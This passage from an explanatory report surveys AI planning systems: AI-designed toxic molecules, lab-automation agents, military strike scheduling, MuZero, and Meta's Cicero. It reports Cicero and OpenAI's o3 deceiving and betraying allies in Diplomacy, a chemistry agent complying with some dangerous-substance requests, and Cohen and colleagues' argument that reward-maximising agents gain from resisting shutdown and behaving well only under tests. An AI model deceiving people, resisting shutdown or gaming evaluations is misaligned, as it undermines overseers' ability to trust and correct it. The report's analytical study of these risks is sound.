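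MegaSyn designs molecules but does not plan how to make them. The researchers did not run retrosynthesis software on the candidates, assess whether anyone could make them, or make any themselves. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they were uneasy about having gone even this far and decided not to narrow down the results.

The toxicity of the new molecules was also only predicted. Most of the chemicals used to train the toxicity model were pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and the candidates had quite different properties, so the model may have been unreliable for them. The list did include several known chemical weapons that were absent from the training data, so it was not meaningless. But the experiment produced 40,000 candidates, and nobody knows how many of the new ones are toxic, stable or possible to make, so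 the summary people sometimes give, "40,000 chemical weapons in six hours", is wrong.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory failed in practice. She thought it could be premature to regulate the software without evidence that it makes weapons easier to develop. Elana Fertig, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, replied in effect that getting candidates quickly could still speed up the process. Both can be right, since the time saved matters only to a group that can do the remaining work.

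The experiment is relevant to safeguards because many controls depend on lists of known chemicals, and software that proposes thousands of new molecules makes those lists less complete. The researchers used an ordinary 2015 Mac and needed neither a frontier model nor a data centre.

### Coscientist, ChemCrow and their successors

Two systems from 2023, often mentioned together, connected language models to chemical software and laboratory equipment. Only one of them included a retrosynthesis planner.

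In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues described ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools, including a synthesis planner from IBM. GPT-4 controlled when the planner ran, combined its route with information from other tools and prepared instructions for a robotic laboratory. The robots made an insect repellent and three catalysts. When the laboratory's software rejected a procedure, ChemCrow revised it until it passed.

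The planner and other tools helped most with unfamiliar molecules. GPT-4 alone could recall how to make well-known ones, but its answers about others were often fluent but wrong. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers overall. When Bran and colleagues used a language model as the grader, it gave GPT-4 alone higher marks, apparently because it rewarded polished writing and missed chemical errors. Rachel's results therefore call for caution, because the only graders of its overall routes were two language models. Both gave Rachel the highest average, although one rated GPT-5.5 alone nearly as highly.

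Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) described the second system, Coscientist, in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*. Its "planner" is GPT-4, which can search the web, read equipment manuals, write code and control laboratory machines. Coscientist searched for published procedures to find out how to make a compound, so its success is not evidence about retrosynthesis software.

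Boiko and colleagues asked Coscientist how to make seven common compounds and scored its answers from one to five, counting anything below three as a failure. With web search, it scored five in every attempt for four compounds, including aspirin and paracetamol. On two others, it scored lower than some models without web search. In a separate test, Coscientist designed two well-known types of reaction and ran them on laboratory robots, and chemical analysis confirmed the products. People had to move some sample plates between machines by hand.

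ChemCrow and Coscientist also approached safety differently. ChemCrow compares the molecules in a request with lists of controlled chemicals and stops if it finds a match. This is dependable for listed chemicals, but it misses new dangerous molecules like those MegaSyn might generate. Coscientist relied more on the language model to refuse dangerous requests. In an early version of their paper, Boiko and colleagues reported asking it for 11 dangerous or illegal substances. It refused seven requests and complied with four, although nobody made any of the substances. Newer models have stronger safeguards, so these figures are a poor guide to what a similar system would do today.

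The most advanced successors work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project that connected GPT-5.4 to Molecule.one's Maria and its automated laboratory. GPT-5.4 proposed thousands of research ideas, and chemists chose four to test. Maria turned the chosen ideas into detailed laboratory instructions, ran the experiments and returned the results to GPT-5.4, which suggested what to try next.

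One idea led to 10,080 reactions over two rounds and raised the average yield of a reaction used in drug research from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the work by hand for 14 pairs of ingredients and found an improvement for 11. Laboratory tests also supported two of the other three ideas. The project covered a single type of reaction and did not test the planning of whole routes. But such experiments can record failed reactions, which published chemistry often leaves out, and those records could lead to better planners.

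People still wrote the prompts, corrected the experimental plans, prepared materials and helped run the laboratory. OpenAI says three months passed between the first prompt and sharing the results with outside experts.

A second project, with Google's Gemini 4, took 31 days. *Искусственный интеллект ускоряет научные открытия*, a Ukrainian news report, says that the system planned 384 experiments in half an hour and that chemists then checked and corrected the plan. The first experiments fell short of expectations. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, said that laboratories are designed around people, and that details nobody had noticed become obstacles when someone tries to automate them. *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті* (Сизов, 2026) quotes these remarks and adds that the project would have failed without people, though it saved them much of the work.

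The safeguards in the OpenAI project depended on this human involvement. Chemists selected the proposals, reviewed the plans and controlled the equipment, and OpenAI had designed the system to refuse harmful requests. Rachel has fewer such barriers. Its developers have published the code, and the checks they describe look for chemical mistakes rather than harmful purposes. As with Incalmo, the main remaining barrier is the hosted language model's safeguards, which a capable open model might lack.

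## Military logistics and strike planning

Armed forces have much less trouble carrying out a plan than a novice with a good synthesis route, who may still fail at the first reaction. Armed forces already have the vehicles, trained crews and staff who keep the data up to date, so faster planning can quickly lead to faster action. The US military first showed this on a large scale with transport.

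### DART in the Gulf crisis

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began moving an army to Saudi Arabia. The military keeps the details of such a move in a large database of everything it has to transport. US Transportation Command needed to know whether the available ships, aircraft and ports could deliver it all on time. According to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), creating or changing such a database often took longer than the crisis it was meant for.

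DARPA started DART as a testbed for research on planning and scheduling. In the autumn of 1990 its developers, led by the company BBN, rushed to make it useful to Transportation Command. Transportation Command and US European Command both used it that winter. A staff officer could edit the plan, view it on a map and run a simulation of the transport. If the simulation showed that a port would be overloaded, the officer could change the plan and try again. Each round had often taken days. According to DART's developers, it took minutes with DART and a similar tool, JFAST.

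DART left much of the search for a good plan to people. The division of work resembles LLM-Modulo, with an officer in place of the language model and a simulation in place of the checker. Berliner and colleagues also wrote that existing systems could perform all the major functions in some form. They blamed the delays on old technology, and their list of what was missing included modern workstations, relational databases and graphical interfaces, but no planning methods. Grosz and Davis (1994), in *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems*, gave AI research more credit and named DART's planning techniques as an example of its early benefits. Both accounts may be right, but a good part of the time saved probably came from better computers.

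### Did DART repay DARPA?

DART is best known for the claim, repeated in the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that it paid back everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. An early version of the claim appears in the US Commerce Department's 1994 report *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, which states that DART "reportedly" more than offset the agency's AI spending. The passage gives no calculation or source.

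The claim changed as people repeated it. *Smart Planning* (Tate, 1996) cited the Commerce report but extended the claim from DARPA's AI investment to the whole US government's. *Realizing the Ultimate Promises of Computing* (Waltz, 1996) attributed the claim to DARPA itself, which would mean the agency was judging its own investment. DARPA had a motive to be generous, since the Commerce report also describes growing pressure on defence researchers to show results as budgets fell.

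*Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* puts the cost of a typical mission at $280,000 and the number of missions at more than 25,000 by August 1991, so the whole airlift cost roughly $7 billion. If DARPA had spent an average of $40 million a year on AI, an invented figure, it would have spent $1.2 billion over 30 years. To recoup that, DART would have had to save about a sixth of the cost of the airlift, or a similar amount on shipping.

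Savings of that size are possible but hard to attribute to DART, partly because the Military Airlift Command used a different program, ADANS, to schedule its aircraft and crews. Berliner and colleagues listed DART's benefits as faster processing, easier use and better databases, but gave no dollar figure. It would be easier to believe that DART saved enough to cover the research programme that produced it, which Tate says cost about $66 million from 1989 to 1998, less than 1% of the cost of the airlift.

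DART is good evidence that planning software can help a large military move faster. The claim that it repaid DARPA's investment in AI is better read as praise than as a financial calculation.

### Scheduling air strikes

Assigning aircraft to places is a standard problem in mathematical optimisation, and relief flights show how it works. Suppose aircraft A can reach the northern airfield in one hour and the southern one in two, while aircraft B needs two hours for the northern one and six for the southern one. Sending A on its shortest trip leaves B with the six-hour flight, for a total of seven hours. Swapping them takes only four. In general, the program chooses values of xᵢⱼ to minimise

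Σ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the cost of sending aircraft i to place j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the aircraft goes there and 0 if it does not. Each aircraft gets one place and each place one aircraft. Twenty aircraft and 20 places allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, but a method published in 1955 finds the best one without trying them all.

The program doesn't check whether the places on its list are correct. If someone has entered the wrong airfield, it will plan an efficient flight there. In a relief operation this wastes fuel, but the same mistake in a list of targets for air strikes can kill the wrong people.

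Israel's military uses a system called Fire Factory to plan air strikes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023), Fire Factory takes targets that the military has approved, calculates how much ammunition is needed, assigns thousands of targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. A separate system processes large amounts of data to recommend targets. Israel has not published Fire Factory's algorithm, so it may not use classical optimisation, but the task doesn't require a language model. According to IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean research institute, Fire Factory was first used in combat in Gaza in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

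People often confuse Israel's target-finding system with Fire Factory, which schedules strikes, when they discuss the war that began in October 2023. Brumfiel (2023) reported in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December, or roughly 360 for each day of fighting. That pace would be hard to sustain without automated scheduling. But no public figures show how many of those strikes Fire Factory scheduled, or how many the military could have organised without it.

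*Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that most of the civilian harm from Israeli air strikes was intentional and accounted for, because the Israeli military knew the conditions around its targets in detail and had a wide choice of weapons. On that view, the decisive choices were what to strike and how much harm to accept. A scheduler mainly affects how many such choices a military can act on in a day, so efficient scheduling does not explain who was killed.

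### What is public about Maven

The US military's Maven Smart System, a software platform from Palantir, is harder to separate into its parts. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video, an image classification task that involves no planning. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

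More than 100,000 people use Maven (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and the Marine Corps expanded its licences in October 2026. These numbers are weak evidence of Maven's role in lethal planning, because they include people who use it to prepare budgets as well as strikes. The best public evidence about targeting is from 2024, when Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that an Army corps using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. She was describing the effect of the whole platform and years of practice, so her comparison does not show how much of the reduction in staff came from planning software.

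| Job | Israel | Maven | Thunderforge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find possible targets | Separate recommendation system | Image recognition, with other data | Not an announced function |
| Assign forces and make schedules | Fire Factory | Little public detail | Resource allocation and simulation |
| Read and write text | Not part of the 2023 description | AI tool for operational reports, added in 2026 | Language models and agents |

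The reporting tool in the table, described in *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026), probably relies on a language model. But public descriptions don't separate Maven's image recognition, optimisation and language models clearly enough for an outsider to judge what each contributes. An evaluation of the language model alone would miss the other two, as it would have with Incalmo.

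### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a US programme designed to combine language models with conventional planning tools. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave Scale AI the main contract. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Scale would supply AI agents, Microsoft would supply the language models, and the defence company Anduril would provide its Lattice software platform. The US commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific were to use it first. The planned functions included war games and resource allocation, according to Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025).

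By October 2026 both commands were using it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in Breaking Defense, states that planning teams with AI agents completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, and that their work was as good or better. Mission analysis is an early stage of planning, in which staff work out what their orders require and what might prevent them from succeeding.

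The evidence for this figure is weak. The summary attributes it to independent testing by "a leading defense research organization" but does not name the organisation or give the number of teams. Scale AI uses the same figure to advertise an eBook on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. A gain of this size is plausible, and much smaller than the one DART's developers reported, but the figure would be far more useful with a named tester and a published method.

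Perhaps more importantly, AI agents can, according to the same summary, build a scenario for a military simulation in hours, a job that traditionally took weeks of specialist coding. A scenario serves much the same purpose as a domain model, since it specifies what forces exist and what they can do. If the claim is true, language models are removing the same bottleneck in military planning that they have begun to remove in PDDL planning. The same weakness would also carry over. A simulation built on a wrong assumption about fuel or enemy strength will make bad plans look sound, and officers may trust the result because a simulation produced it. Scale's eBook lists this tendency, automation bias, among the risks to manage.

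Other parts of the US military are testing similar tools. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system that had to build courses of action (alternative plans for a commander to choose between) at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025.

### Do the existing checks cover planners?

Military planning is the clearest case so far in which software without a language model increases the ability to kill large numbers of people. Scheduling software can help a state strike more targets in a day, but the laboratories that test frontier models for dangerous capabilities do not test it. If neglect is defined by what those tests leave out, this would be the biggest omission.

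But those tests mainly concern marginal risk, and a state with an air force can already bomb its enemies. A laboratory in San Francisco also has neither access to Fire Factory nor authority over it. The natural checks are the military's own testing, legal review of new weapons and the law of armed conflict, which requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems from its scope, which leaves them to such checks.

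Most of the rules on checking military systems concern weapons, and a planner is not obviously a weapon, so the rules may not cover it. The main US policy is Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

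A scheduler that waits for an officer's approval does not meet that definition. The directive mentions software that prioritises targets an operator has selected, but as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, which do not normally need the senior approval. A planning program on a headquarters computer, separate from any weapon, may not fall under the directive, though it would still have to pass ordinary software testing.

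International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only gives advice counts. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. States seldom publish their reviews, so outsiders can't tell how often they have examined planning software or whether they have rejected any.

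Independent testing has also weakened in the United States. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half. The cut does not prove that anyone tested Maven or Thunderforge badly, but it leaves fewer people to check the testing.

That leaves the human reviewer as the main safeguard. An Israeli official said that people vet and approve individual targets and raid plans (The Japan Times, 2023, reprinting the Bloomberg report). How much protection this gives depends on how long reviewers spend on each target. Reviewing 360 targets a day would take 60 hours of work at ten minutes each, but only two hours at 20 seconds each. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that some had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by a target-recommendation system. The military disputed the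 account and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

That report concerned target selection, not Fire Factory. A faster scheduler could still add to the pressure on reviewers, because human review becomes the slowest step once planning takes minutes. A military could respond by hiring more reviewers or by limiting targets to the number its reviewers can properly examine. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor Article 36 sets a minimum time for review.

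Militaries could test conventional schedulers more thoroughly than they can test language models. A tester can run the same inputs many times, confirm that the schedule respects every limit, and see which change in the data altered the result. The public record doesn't show whether militaries actually test schedulers more thoroughly.

### The Geneva decision

Governments had a chance to write new rules in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. The treaty restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

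In an all-night session that ended on November 21, the conference agreed that states should "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding that it would be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that treats this as a failure and blames Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weak result to both Russia and the United States.

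Even a binding treaty might not cover planning software. Earlier drafts concerned systems that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention, whereas Fire Factory's users say it proposes a schedule that a person then approves. Negotiators could extend the rules to software that advises people, for example by requiring records of what the software proposed and how long the reviewer took. Compliance would be much harder to verify than with a ban on a type of weapon, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can see how an officer uses a program.

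### Armed groups outside the state

There seems to be no public evidence that a terrorist or rebel group has used an automated planner to assign or schedule strikes. As with criminal hackers, a lack of software is unlikely to be the reason, because companies use similar optimisation programs to plan deliveries, and some of these programs are free.

A small group has little to gain from an automated scheduler. Three vehicles can be assigned to three destinations in only six ways, which a person can compare in a minute. Optimisation helps when an organisation has hundreds of vehicles, a long list of tasks and reliable data about both, and few groups outside governments have all of these. Cheap drones could change that by letting a group operate many more vehicles at once. Even then, the group would need accurate and current information about its targets, which a scheduler does not provide.

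## Planning agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the planners described so far depend on people to write their domain models. A strike scheduler, for example, plans only with the aircraft, airfields and targets that someone has entered. A reinforcement learning agent can instead practise in an environment, learn from the results how that environment responds, and plan with what it has learned, so nobody has to write a domain model. Some researchers think the most dangerous future systems will come from this line of work and not from language models.

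### MuZero

In 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built AlphaZero, which became stronger than any human at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It still needed the rules, because its tree search used them to work out the position after each move it considered. MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the rules. It consists of three functions, all neural networks that train together:

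s = h(o)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

The function h turns an observation o, such as the last few screens of a video game, into an internal state s, a large array of numbers. The function g takes a state and an action a and predicts the immediate reward r and the next state s′. The function f takes a state and estimates how promising each action is (p) and the total reward still to come (v).

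To choose a move, MuZero applies its dynamics function g repeatedly to predict where different sequences of actions would lead. Monte Carlo tree search uses the policy p and value estimate v to decide which sequences to extend. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in video games. Training adjusted all three networks to reduce the difference between MuZero's predictions and what actually happened.

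Suppose MuZero practised the delivery task as a video game. Early on, it would often try to load the package in Leeds while the truck was in York, and nothing would happen. After enough failures, g would predict no progress from that action and the search would stop choosing it. A classical planner with the faulty domain model would keep making the same mistake.

| | Classical planner | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
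| Rules | A person writes them | Learned from practice |
| State | A list of named facts | Numbers without labels |
| Aim | Reach a stated goal | Collect as much reward as possible |
| Guarantee | Plans work if the model is right | None |
| To start on a new task | Write a new model | Train again |

MuZero set a record across 57 Atari video games, matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go. It had a little help with the rules, because the game environment supplied the legal moves in the current position, though not in the positions MuZero simulated while planning.

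People also had to supply an environment where mistakes did no harm. MuZero used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or about ten and a half years of continuous play, which computers completed in 12 hours. A chemist could not run failed reactions for ten years. Later programs learn from much less play. EfficientZero, a 2021 successor, beat a human tester's score on the typical Atari game after two hours of play.

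Agents can practice more easily on a simulated computer network than on a real one. In 2021, Microsoft released a simulator called CyberBattleSim so that researchers could study how reinforcement-learning agents spread through a network. Microsoft made it too abstract for agents to use their skills on real systems. A more realistic simulator would be more useful to both attackers and defenders, but an agent can still learn quirks that exist only in the simulator.

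To test a system like MuZero for dangerous abilities, evaluators would have to build a dangerous environment and train the agent in it, much as they would write a dangerous domain model to test a classical planner. What the agent had learned would also be harder to inspect than a domain model, because the agent's internal states have no labels.

### How Cicero chose its moves and messages

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Seven players negotiate non-binding agreements in private, then write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at Meta built Cicero to play it. They gave Cicero the rules, so it mainly had to learn how people play.

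Cicero began each turn by predicting what all seven players would do, using the board, the conversation so far and patterns from human games. It then improved on those predictions with the formula

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where π(a) is the new probability of move a, τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose it, and Q(a) is its expected score. The number λ sets how closely the result stays to human habits. Suppose humans choose a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold one 20%, and their expected scores are 0.2 and 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the bold move's probability rises to 65%. With λ = 1, it reaches only 23%. Cicero repeated this calculation for every player, because the value of each move depends on what the others do. Staying fairly close to human habits was important, since a program that trains only against itself can develop conventions that human allies don't understand.

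The planner then passed the language model an "intent", which listed the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it sought from the recipient. If Cicero was playing France, and the intent was for France to keep its army at home and Germany to move north, the language model would propose this to Germany. The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and was trained on messages from more than 40,000 human games. Cicero's software discarded draft messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or would have damaged Cicero's position. After each exchange, the planner could revise the intent.

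Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games. It scored more than double the human average (25.8% against 12.4%) and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

Cicero's success probably came mostly from its planner. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently won through better strategy, but it was worse than people at persuading others. An evaluator who tested only its small language model would have seen that it wrote fluent messages, but would have missed most of what made Cicero strong.

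### The dispute over deception

Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. The planner gave the language model the moves it currently planned, so Cicero was not supposed to promise moves it didn't plan to make. Its developers also tried to keep dishonest messages out of the data used to teach it to connect words with moves.

Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to attack England. It then offered to protect England and, once England believed the offer, told Germany. In another exchange, after a ten-minute outage, it claimed to have been on the phone with a girlfriend. Meta replied that Cicero was purely a research project and that the company had no plans to use it in products.

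Cicero's messages could describe its next move accurately and still mislead other players over a whole game. Some of the broken promises fit Meta's description, because Cicero could make a promise that matched its plan and then change the plan. The offer to England is harder to explain that way. The filter that removed damaging messages also allowed Cicero to withhold its plans from a player it was about to attack, although Diplomacy players expect that from one another.

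Language models have since played Diplomacy without a planner like Cicero's. In June 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every had 18 of them play one another. OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by misleading its allies, and recorded some planned betrayals in a private diary. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was much more honest and lost after accepting the promise of a four-way draw, which the game did not allow. Richelieu (2024) gave a language model a memory and practice games against itself. Its developers reported that it did somewhat better than Cicero when the two played each other.

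Neither result is comparable to Cicero's league record, because the opponents were other programs. No published league of similar size seems to have tested language models without a planner against people. Still, Duffy's games cast doubt on whether strategic deception requires a separate planner, and evaluators already test systems like o3.

### The case against building long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, meaning systems designed to make plans and to prefer the plan they expect to best serve a goal over a long period. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

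The article's argument starts with an agent that maximises reward and people who can withhold it. According to *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press release about the article, this "strongly incentivizes the AI system to take humans out of the loop". Suppose an agent earns one point a day and its operators intend to switch it off after ten days. If it obeys, it earns 10 points. If it resists, it has a probability p of succeeding and earning a point a day until its planning horizon. If it fails, it earns nothing. With a horizon of 12 days, resisting gives a higher expected reward only if 12p > 10, so the agent needs a better than 83% chance of success. With a horizon of 1,000 days, a chance of just over 1% is enough.

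Cohen and colleagues thought that testing was unlikely to reveal this tendency. An agent that recognised a test would have a reason to behave well until it was over, and a test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape control would itself be dangerous. They therefore wanted strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents, and they also proposed mandatory reporting.

A delivery planner fits most of the definition, since it makes long plans and can prefer cheaper ones. But its domain model contains no action that would stop anyone from switching it off, so its search cannot produce the plan that Cohen and colleagues feared. MuZero had the same limitation in chess. The argument applies to an agent whose learned model includes the people in charge of it and whose actions can affect them, such as a very capable agent with access to the internet.

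It also assumes that an agent trained with reward will pursue reward. The researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that this doesn't follow, because reward changes a network during training and the finished network may aim at something else. This objection is weaker for a program like MuZero, which explicitly searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward and value. On this point, planners that search with a learned model may be a greater concern than language models.

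### Byrnes's argument for a different route

In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, predicts that language models will never become superintelligent but that a different kind of learning program will. He calls it "brain-like AGI" and expects it to combine reinforcement learning with planning over a learned model.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. A single brain design, specified by a fairly small genome, let people invent farming, science and rockets without anyone redesigning it for each task. Some learning method must therefore be capable of this, and Byrnes thinks it is fairly simple and nobody has discovered it yet. He thinks language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which gives them useful abilities quickly but limits how far they can go beyond existing knowledge.

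Byrnes also guesses that the new method would need about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousandth of that is 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, which a gaming graphics card performing 10¹⁴ a second could complete in about nine and a half months. Training such a system would take thousands of times less computation than the thresholds in current laws. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people and organisations could build one.

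He also expects little warning. He thinks superintelligence would follow the first version that looks relevant to general AI after at most about 30 person-years of research and two years of calendar time. Capability tests might not help much in that period because the system would keep learning. It could fail a test because it did not understand the subject, then work the subject out within days.

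If Byrnes is right about how much computation is needed, the controls that Cohen and colleagues proposed would be nearly impossible to enforce, because many people would already have the necessary resources at home. But his estimate is also the weakest part of his case. It rests on his view of which computations the brain performs, and neuroscientists still disagree about that. The brain shows that a general learner can exist, but not that programmers will find its method soon or that it would need only a graphics card to run.

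One reader replied in the discussion of *Foom and Doom 1* that a simple idea can take years to turn into a working system. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but they took many years of research to develop. The reader added that developers could combine a new method with imitation or existing language models, which would make progress more gradual and easier to notice.

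### How far language models have come

Progress since 2025 has weakened the claim that imitation keeps language models close to existing human knowledge. Byrnes had given the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a discovery that can elude people for a long time despite a large prize. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that someone at dinner the night before had asked whether it would take AI several more years.

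Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and argued that current AI could not have done it alone. This fairly limits what the proof shows about AI autonomy, but the proof still contradicts the idea that AI cannot go beyond existing knowledge, because no human knew it.

Byrnes had already changed his wording by then. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, from early 2026, he regretted saying that language models would "plateau", since chess engines also keep improving without becoming generally intelligent. He said he was somewhat surprised by what language models could do, but still expected them to struggle on tasks unlike anything in their training data. Mathematics suits them because a computer can check every step of a proof. Nothing checks a plan for a new company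 as quickly or reliably, so the hypothesis could be proved wrong without showing whether language models can learn to run a company.

Reinforcement learning is also now a large part of how companies train language models. The model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that passed a check. Dwarkesh Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments in which language models learn to use web browsers or make financial models in Excel. Patel considered this a sign that the language models still couldn't learn on the job, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use.

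This makes language models less distinct from reinforcement-learning agents than they were when Cicero needed a separate planner. A language model trained for long tasks could also meet Cohen and colleagues' definition, so their concern now covers some of the systems that evaluators test most. Evaluators can at least read a language model's written reasoning for signs of a harmful plan, which they cannot do with MuZero's array of numbers.

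Compute-based rules have another weakness that does not depend on Byrnes's prediction. *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) argues that training scale is a poor guide to what agents can do when their abilities come from computation during use. For example, when DeepMind gave MuZero 50 seconds per move in Go instead of a tenth of a second, with no additional training, its rating rose by more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and a top professional.

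DeepMind's *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists technological paradigm shifts as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself, all of which could build on language models.

### Companies built on other approaches

Investors have put billions of dollars into the possibility that language models are not the best route. The closest successor to MuZero is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion and later hired three veterans of DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner"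 that would discover all knowledge from its own experience, without pre-training or imitation. The British government has also invested through Sovereign AI.

AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion for "world models", which predict how a situation will develop. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun considers language models a dead end. Like MuZero, his approach uses a model that predicts an abstract summary of what comes next rather than every pixel. LeCun's former team at Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, then planned a robot arm's movements by predicting the result of each option. It succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that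 papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported the theory behind the method but found that current models were still brittle.

Two other companies show how much these approaches differ. Oak Lab, founded by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed, wants to build agents that never stop learning. In September 2026, World Labs released Atlas, a model that generates and simulates three-dimensional scenes. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) lists helping robots plan their actions among the uses of world models, but a model that predicts scenes is only one part of a planner. World Labs says the chipmaker AMD has agreed to buy it.

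None of these companies has publicly shown a system whose general ability is close to that of a frontier language model. In September 2026, Michael Rabbat of AMI Labs said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Ineffable confirmed its new hires to Kahn but declined to say more.

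Even less information is public about how these companies test for risk. The most specific statement seems to be Silver's, in Wired's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026). Silver said that developing agents inside simulations would help with safety, because researchers could watch how an agent treated others, including less intelligent ones. He described an intention to observe behaviour, but the company has not published how it would decide what counts as dangerous or what it would do in response. The companies may be testing more than they have announced, and their systems are at such an early stage that there may be little to test.

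Watching agents in a simulation would catch crude problems early and with little effort. But the objection that Cohen and colleagues raised applies here, because a sufficiently capable agent might behave differently once it had real opportunities. Sutton and Javed also argue, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep updating what it knows. If they are right, an agent that behaved well in a simulation would still meet untested situations outside it, and an agent that kept learning would need repeated tests.

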